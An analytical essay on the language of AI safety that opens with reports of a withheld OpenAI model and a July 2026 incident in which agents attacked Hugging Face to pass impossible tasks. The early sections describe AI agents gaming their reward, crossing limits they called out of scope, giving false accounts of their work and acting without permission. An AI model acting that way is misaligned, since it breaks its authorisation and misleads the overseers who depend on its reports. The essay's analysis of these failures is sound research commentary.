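In September OpenAI decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the model fell short in alignment tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation.

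The *Wall Street Journal*'s account, reprinted in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, describes the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in terms of both reliability and alignment. It says that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely and that it did poorly on alignment tests. It also says that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and that, according to Jain, OpenAI had to balance this improvement against staying within scope.

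That trade-off is awkward for anyone who hopes that making agents more robust will also make them aligned. One of the reliability measures in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues gives an agent a higher score for retrying or finding another way when a tool fails. If the obstacle is a missing permission, similar persistence can lead an agent to exceed its limits. OpenAI makes nearly the same point in a heading of its technical report on the July attack, writing that persistence is valuable "but can amplify misalignment".

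### A failure of containment or of alignment

Some commentators treat the July attack mainly as an engineering failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. OpenAI had given agents with strong hacking skills impossible tasks and a shared service that let them reach one another. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, thought the testing was "totally normal" and that the models had become strong enough for a failed test to affect real systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, accepts that the agents were gaming their reward. It argues that nobody can list everything a model might try, so companies should use external controls to limit what it can do. Safety engineers would recognise this advice, because it removes a hazard without requiring anyone to understand the agent.

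Others see the attack as the original worry on a small scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes it as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". A reader of that post suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, but that is also how the machines in Russell's essay do harm.

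Each side explains part of what happened. The agents tried to reach Hugging Face because they were pursuing a passing score, and they succeeded because containment was weak. A company that fixed only the containment might see no further attacks and conclude that the problem had gone away, even though its agents were still trying. To learn anything about their goals, it would have to count failed attempts as well as escapes.

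Repairing the impossible tasks wouldn't show which reading is right either. Both sides would expect fewer violations afterwards, one because the test was no longer faulty and the other because the agents no longer needed to cheat. A better experiment would keep the agents securely contained and vary how clearly the instructions state a limit and whether crossing it improves the score. If agents crossed a vaguely worded limit in 10 runs out of 100, whether or not it helped them, and never crossed a clearly worded one, that would suggest misunderstanding, which better reliability could fix. If they crossed a clearly worded limit in 1 run out of 100 when it gained them nothing and in 30 when it brought a passing score, they would be breaking the rule to pass, and making them more consistent would only make the violations more regular.

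The July transcripts support the second pattern, because the agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway. But the transcripts are weak evidence of how common that pattern is. The 700 agents influenced one another, and about 95 per cent of those involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

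Outsiders would need far more access to run the better experiment. According to The Decoder, METR's proposals include letting them run the same models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Investigators could also remove parts of that data and see how the behaviour changes. If agents stopped crossing limits once OpenAI no longer rewarded persistence at any cost, the cause would be what training had taught them to pursue. If practice with reworded instructions and failing tools stopped them instead, ordinary robustness research would have done more to address the original worry than its critics expect.

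## What happened to the words when companies and governments adopted them

In November 2023 the British government named an international summit after AI safety. By the autumn of 2026 the American government had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and the president had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Whether a word sounds respectable may depend more on who uses it and what listeners think of them than on the word itself. Some of the people who chose milder words around 2015 had assumed that respectability came from the word.

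### Summits and institutes named after safety

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also listed fairness, bias and privacy among the problems to address, so people could support it whether they used "safety" in a wide or a narrow sense. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that week, and Japan, Canada and others followed within about a year.

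The two institutes understood safety differently. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the American institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Alondra Nelson told him that "safety" had always had a broad meaning and that the British had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. She cited Harris's speech in London as evidence that the broad meaning was American policy.

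American lawmakers and officials also disagreed about what "safety" covered. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022, with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The Blueprint's first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", calls for independent audits and narrow limits on the use of data, and Wang reads it as covering discrimination. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A hiring system that ranks women lower could fail the Blueprint's standard without falling under SB 1047, and a model that had passed a bias audit could still help someone attack a power grid.

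Wang's contrast is a little too sharp, because the Blueprint covers algorithmic discrimination in a separate principle rather than under the word "safe". The more important difference Wang describes is that the Blueprint follows conventional safety science, which assesses whether a system's risk is acceptable in normal use, while SB 1047 was partly about malicious use.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used for critical decisions. His objection is close to the safety engineers' point about context. A year later he signed a milder California law, SB 53, in which "safety" still covers something close to the original worry, because it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control over a model that causes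 death or injury.

### The warning that "safety" would become partisan

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. Someone who attended told Albergotti that the wide definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpolitical ones, such as preventing biological weapons. "AI safety" risked coming to mean what conservatives called "woke AI". Google's image generator had recently depicted America's founding fathers as black, and advocates of AI safety feared that such incidents would hurt their cause.

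Yudkowsky wanted different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that researchers on bias were widening the word on purpose, to stop work on extinction risk. He gave no evidence for this, and it conflicts with Krueger's account, in which the people worried about extinction did much of the widening. Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes. Nelson replied that parts of the broad agenda, such as protecting older people from fraud, had support in both parties.

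### How "safety" lost its standing in 2025

The next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance said there on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the published text of his speech, he added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". His main complaint was that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, but he also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias.

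Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

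In March *Wired* reported that the American institute's research partners had received a new version of their agreement with its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The list of skills expected of partners no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and partners were asked to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his department's statement he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept the centre's task of testing models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

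The 2024 warning was therefore largely right about the United States, where officials removed "safety" and "fairness" from the same document. But Vance might not have liked a narrower word much better, since a politician who wants faster development has reason to dislike any word that suggests limits. American party politics also doesn't explain the British change well. A Labour government made it, perhaps partly to stay on good terms with Washington, though the press release doesn't give this reason.

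In both countries, work on bias and fairness lost official support, while work on weapons and cyberattacks continued. Later in 2025 the British institute started a programme to fund alignment research, and in 2026 it was testing whether agents exceed their authority. Yudkowsky had asked for bias and extinction to have different names, and the name "security" partly separated the two.

### How safety differs from security

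*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic and still let a hacker take control, and a medical system can keep its records secret while giving biased advice.

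Their main example is a message. Suppose Alice tells a cleaning robot to clean room 12. She can add a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message *m* by a public rule, *S* = CRC(*m*). If interference changes the 12 to 13, the robot recalculates the number, finds it doesn't match and ignores the message. But a burglar who sends "unlock room 12" can calculate a valid checksum too, so his message passes the check. To keep him out, Alice and the robot need to share a secret key, *k*, so that she can send *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), a code he can't produce without it.

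Neither method helps if Alice's own instruction is bad. If she tells the robot to maximise a score that ignores people's papers, the message arrives intact, the code proves that she sent it, and the robot still throws the papers away. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem. Under their definitions, Russell's worry belongs to safety and the burglar to security, so an institute that worked on only one would leave out the other. People at Bletchley had used "safety" for both. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which grew out of the summit, also includes malicious use.

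Governments often use "security" to mean national security, rather than the technical sense of protecting a system from theft or tampering. A chatbot that helps a terrorist with a weapon threatens national security even if no one has stolen the model or tampered with it. The British institute's list of weapons, fraud and abuse fits this meaning better than the technical one.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a security breach for Hugging Face but a safety failure for OpenAI, because no human attacker had told the agents to do it. A government that assigned accidents to one office and attacks to another would have had to debate which office should investigate.

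### "Superintelligence" as a company name

While "safety" was disappearing from official names, companies were starting to use "superintelligence" in theirs. OpenAI used the idea as a warning in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but closed the team the following May, after both its leaders left. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and the company raised a billion dollars within three months without having a product.

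In mid-2025 Meta put its AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg described a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user reach their own goals. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November and promised a "humanist" version that would stay under human control. Unlike OpenAI, which had named its team after a problem, Meta named its division after something it hoped to offer its users.

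Opponents of superintelligence also used the language of safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The institute's open letter ten years earlier had avoided that language. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 statement, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, so the language wasn't yet associated with one party.

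### The American government's "Super Intelligence"

President Trump told an AI summit in July 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and suggested "genius" instead, according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

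A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports and websites, and not to acknowledge the old terms (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and carries no penalty. NIST, which in 2025 had told research partners to drop the term "AI safety", has posted a notice that it is changing its wording again.

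On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it at length. Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models and to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check these controls. The signatories call the measures critical to "a safe future for everyone". Researchers used to avoid the term in the accord's title, but its promises use the language of AI safety.

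The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vance, who had dismissed safety in Paris, spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies later promised officials they would set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

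The officials came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In his announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump tasked it with ensuring that America continues to lead the world in the technology. In September, his government had agreed to hold talks with China, which it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

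Trump has since threatened to go much further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he criticised a Fox News presenter for using the term and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon require his own term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the commission could question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free speech challenge.

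Some people have followed Trump's lead, including Elon Musk, who corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. Others have reacted against it, including Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, who wrote that he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who backed the phrase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. Kinzinger was responding to Trump's campaign for the phrase, whereas a machine learning researcher who talked about superintelligence in 2015 risked a similar response because colleagues associated the word with science fiction.

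### Why the words changed places

The executive order attributes the new name to AI's growing capabilities. That growth helps explain why companies could put "superintelligence" in their names by 2025 without much ridicule. It can't explain why "safety" lost standing at the same time, because more capable systems give people more reason to worry about safety.

Commercial promise explains the company names better. With a name like Meta Superintelligence Labs, a company signals to investors and recruits that it is aiming for the largest possible payoff, while the word "safety" suggests costs and delays. But Ilya Sutskever's company still raised a great deal of money under the name Safe Superintelligence.

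The government also had an interest in promoting AI. The Hindustan Times article describes the renaming as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump had disliked the word "artificial" for more than a year by then, so public opinion may explain the timing better than it explains why he wanted a new name. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new name had been official for only five weeks, so the result is weak evidence of whether it works.

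National rivalry encourages officials to talk about "security", which they can do while promising to move fast. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an earlier executive order from 2026, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and, in the next paragraph, says that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But officials could still use "safety" despite the rivalry. Wang observed in 2024 that American officials could present limits on chip sales to China as a safety measure.

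Party politics best explains the removal of "safety" in Washington, where a new administration was also removing its predecessor's language about fairness. It explains little about the companies' choice of "superintelligence", which they made before either party had claimed the word. "Safety" therefore fell out of favor and "superintelligence" came into favor for largely separate reasons, and neither change depended on whether Bostrom and Russell had been right.

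### Whether officials mean what Bostrom meant

The American government uses "superintelligence" far more broadly than Bostrom did in 2014. For now, its order defines "Super Intelligence" the way an existing statute defines "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits that description. The order's introduction is a little closer to Bostrom's meaning because it describes the most advanced systems as the start of a new era, but it discusses machines that help people and never mentions machines that people can't control.

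Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a rival definition of artificial superintelligence in September 2026, in a bill to ban it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

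| Use of the word | What it covers | Does a spam filter count? | Does a machine that only equals people count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Far better than people in virtually every domain | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly better than all people at essentially every mental task | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | At least equal to people across a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | No | Yes |
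| Executive Order 14434, 2026 | Everything the statute calls AI | Yes | Yes |

Sanders and Casar share Bostrom's worry but would ban more than he described. Bostrom's term excluded machines that only equal people. Their second test depends on what a system could do to humanity, so a system could meet it without being better than people at most things. The exact wording would matter a great deal to engineers, who could face up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban. A prosecutor might argue that a model that writes software, translates and passes professional exams already matches people across "a broad range" of tasks.

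The government's usage also makes "superintelligence" less useful to people who share Bostrom's worry, a problem similar to the one "AI safety" had once it covered car crashes. If every AI system is called "Super Intelligence", a voter who hears that someone wants to ban superintelligence may think of the chatbot on her phone.

Trump's order gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new federal definition, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress can make it law. The bills to ban superintelligence will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their supporters would have to introduce them again. Congress could then be considering both a proposal to make "Super Intelligence" the legal name for AI and a proposal to imprison people who build superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who supports a ban, wants Democrats to put it at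 the top of their agenda on the first day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.
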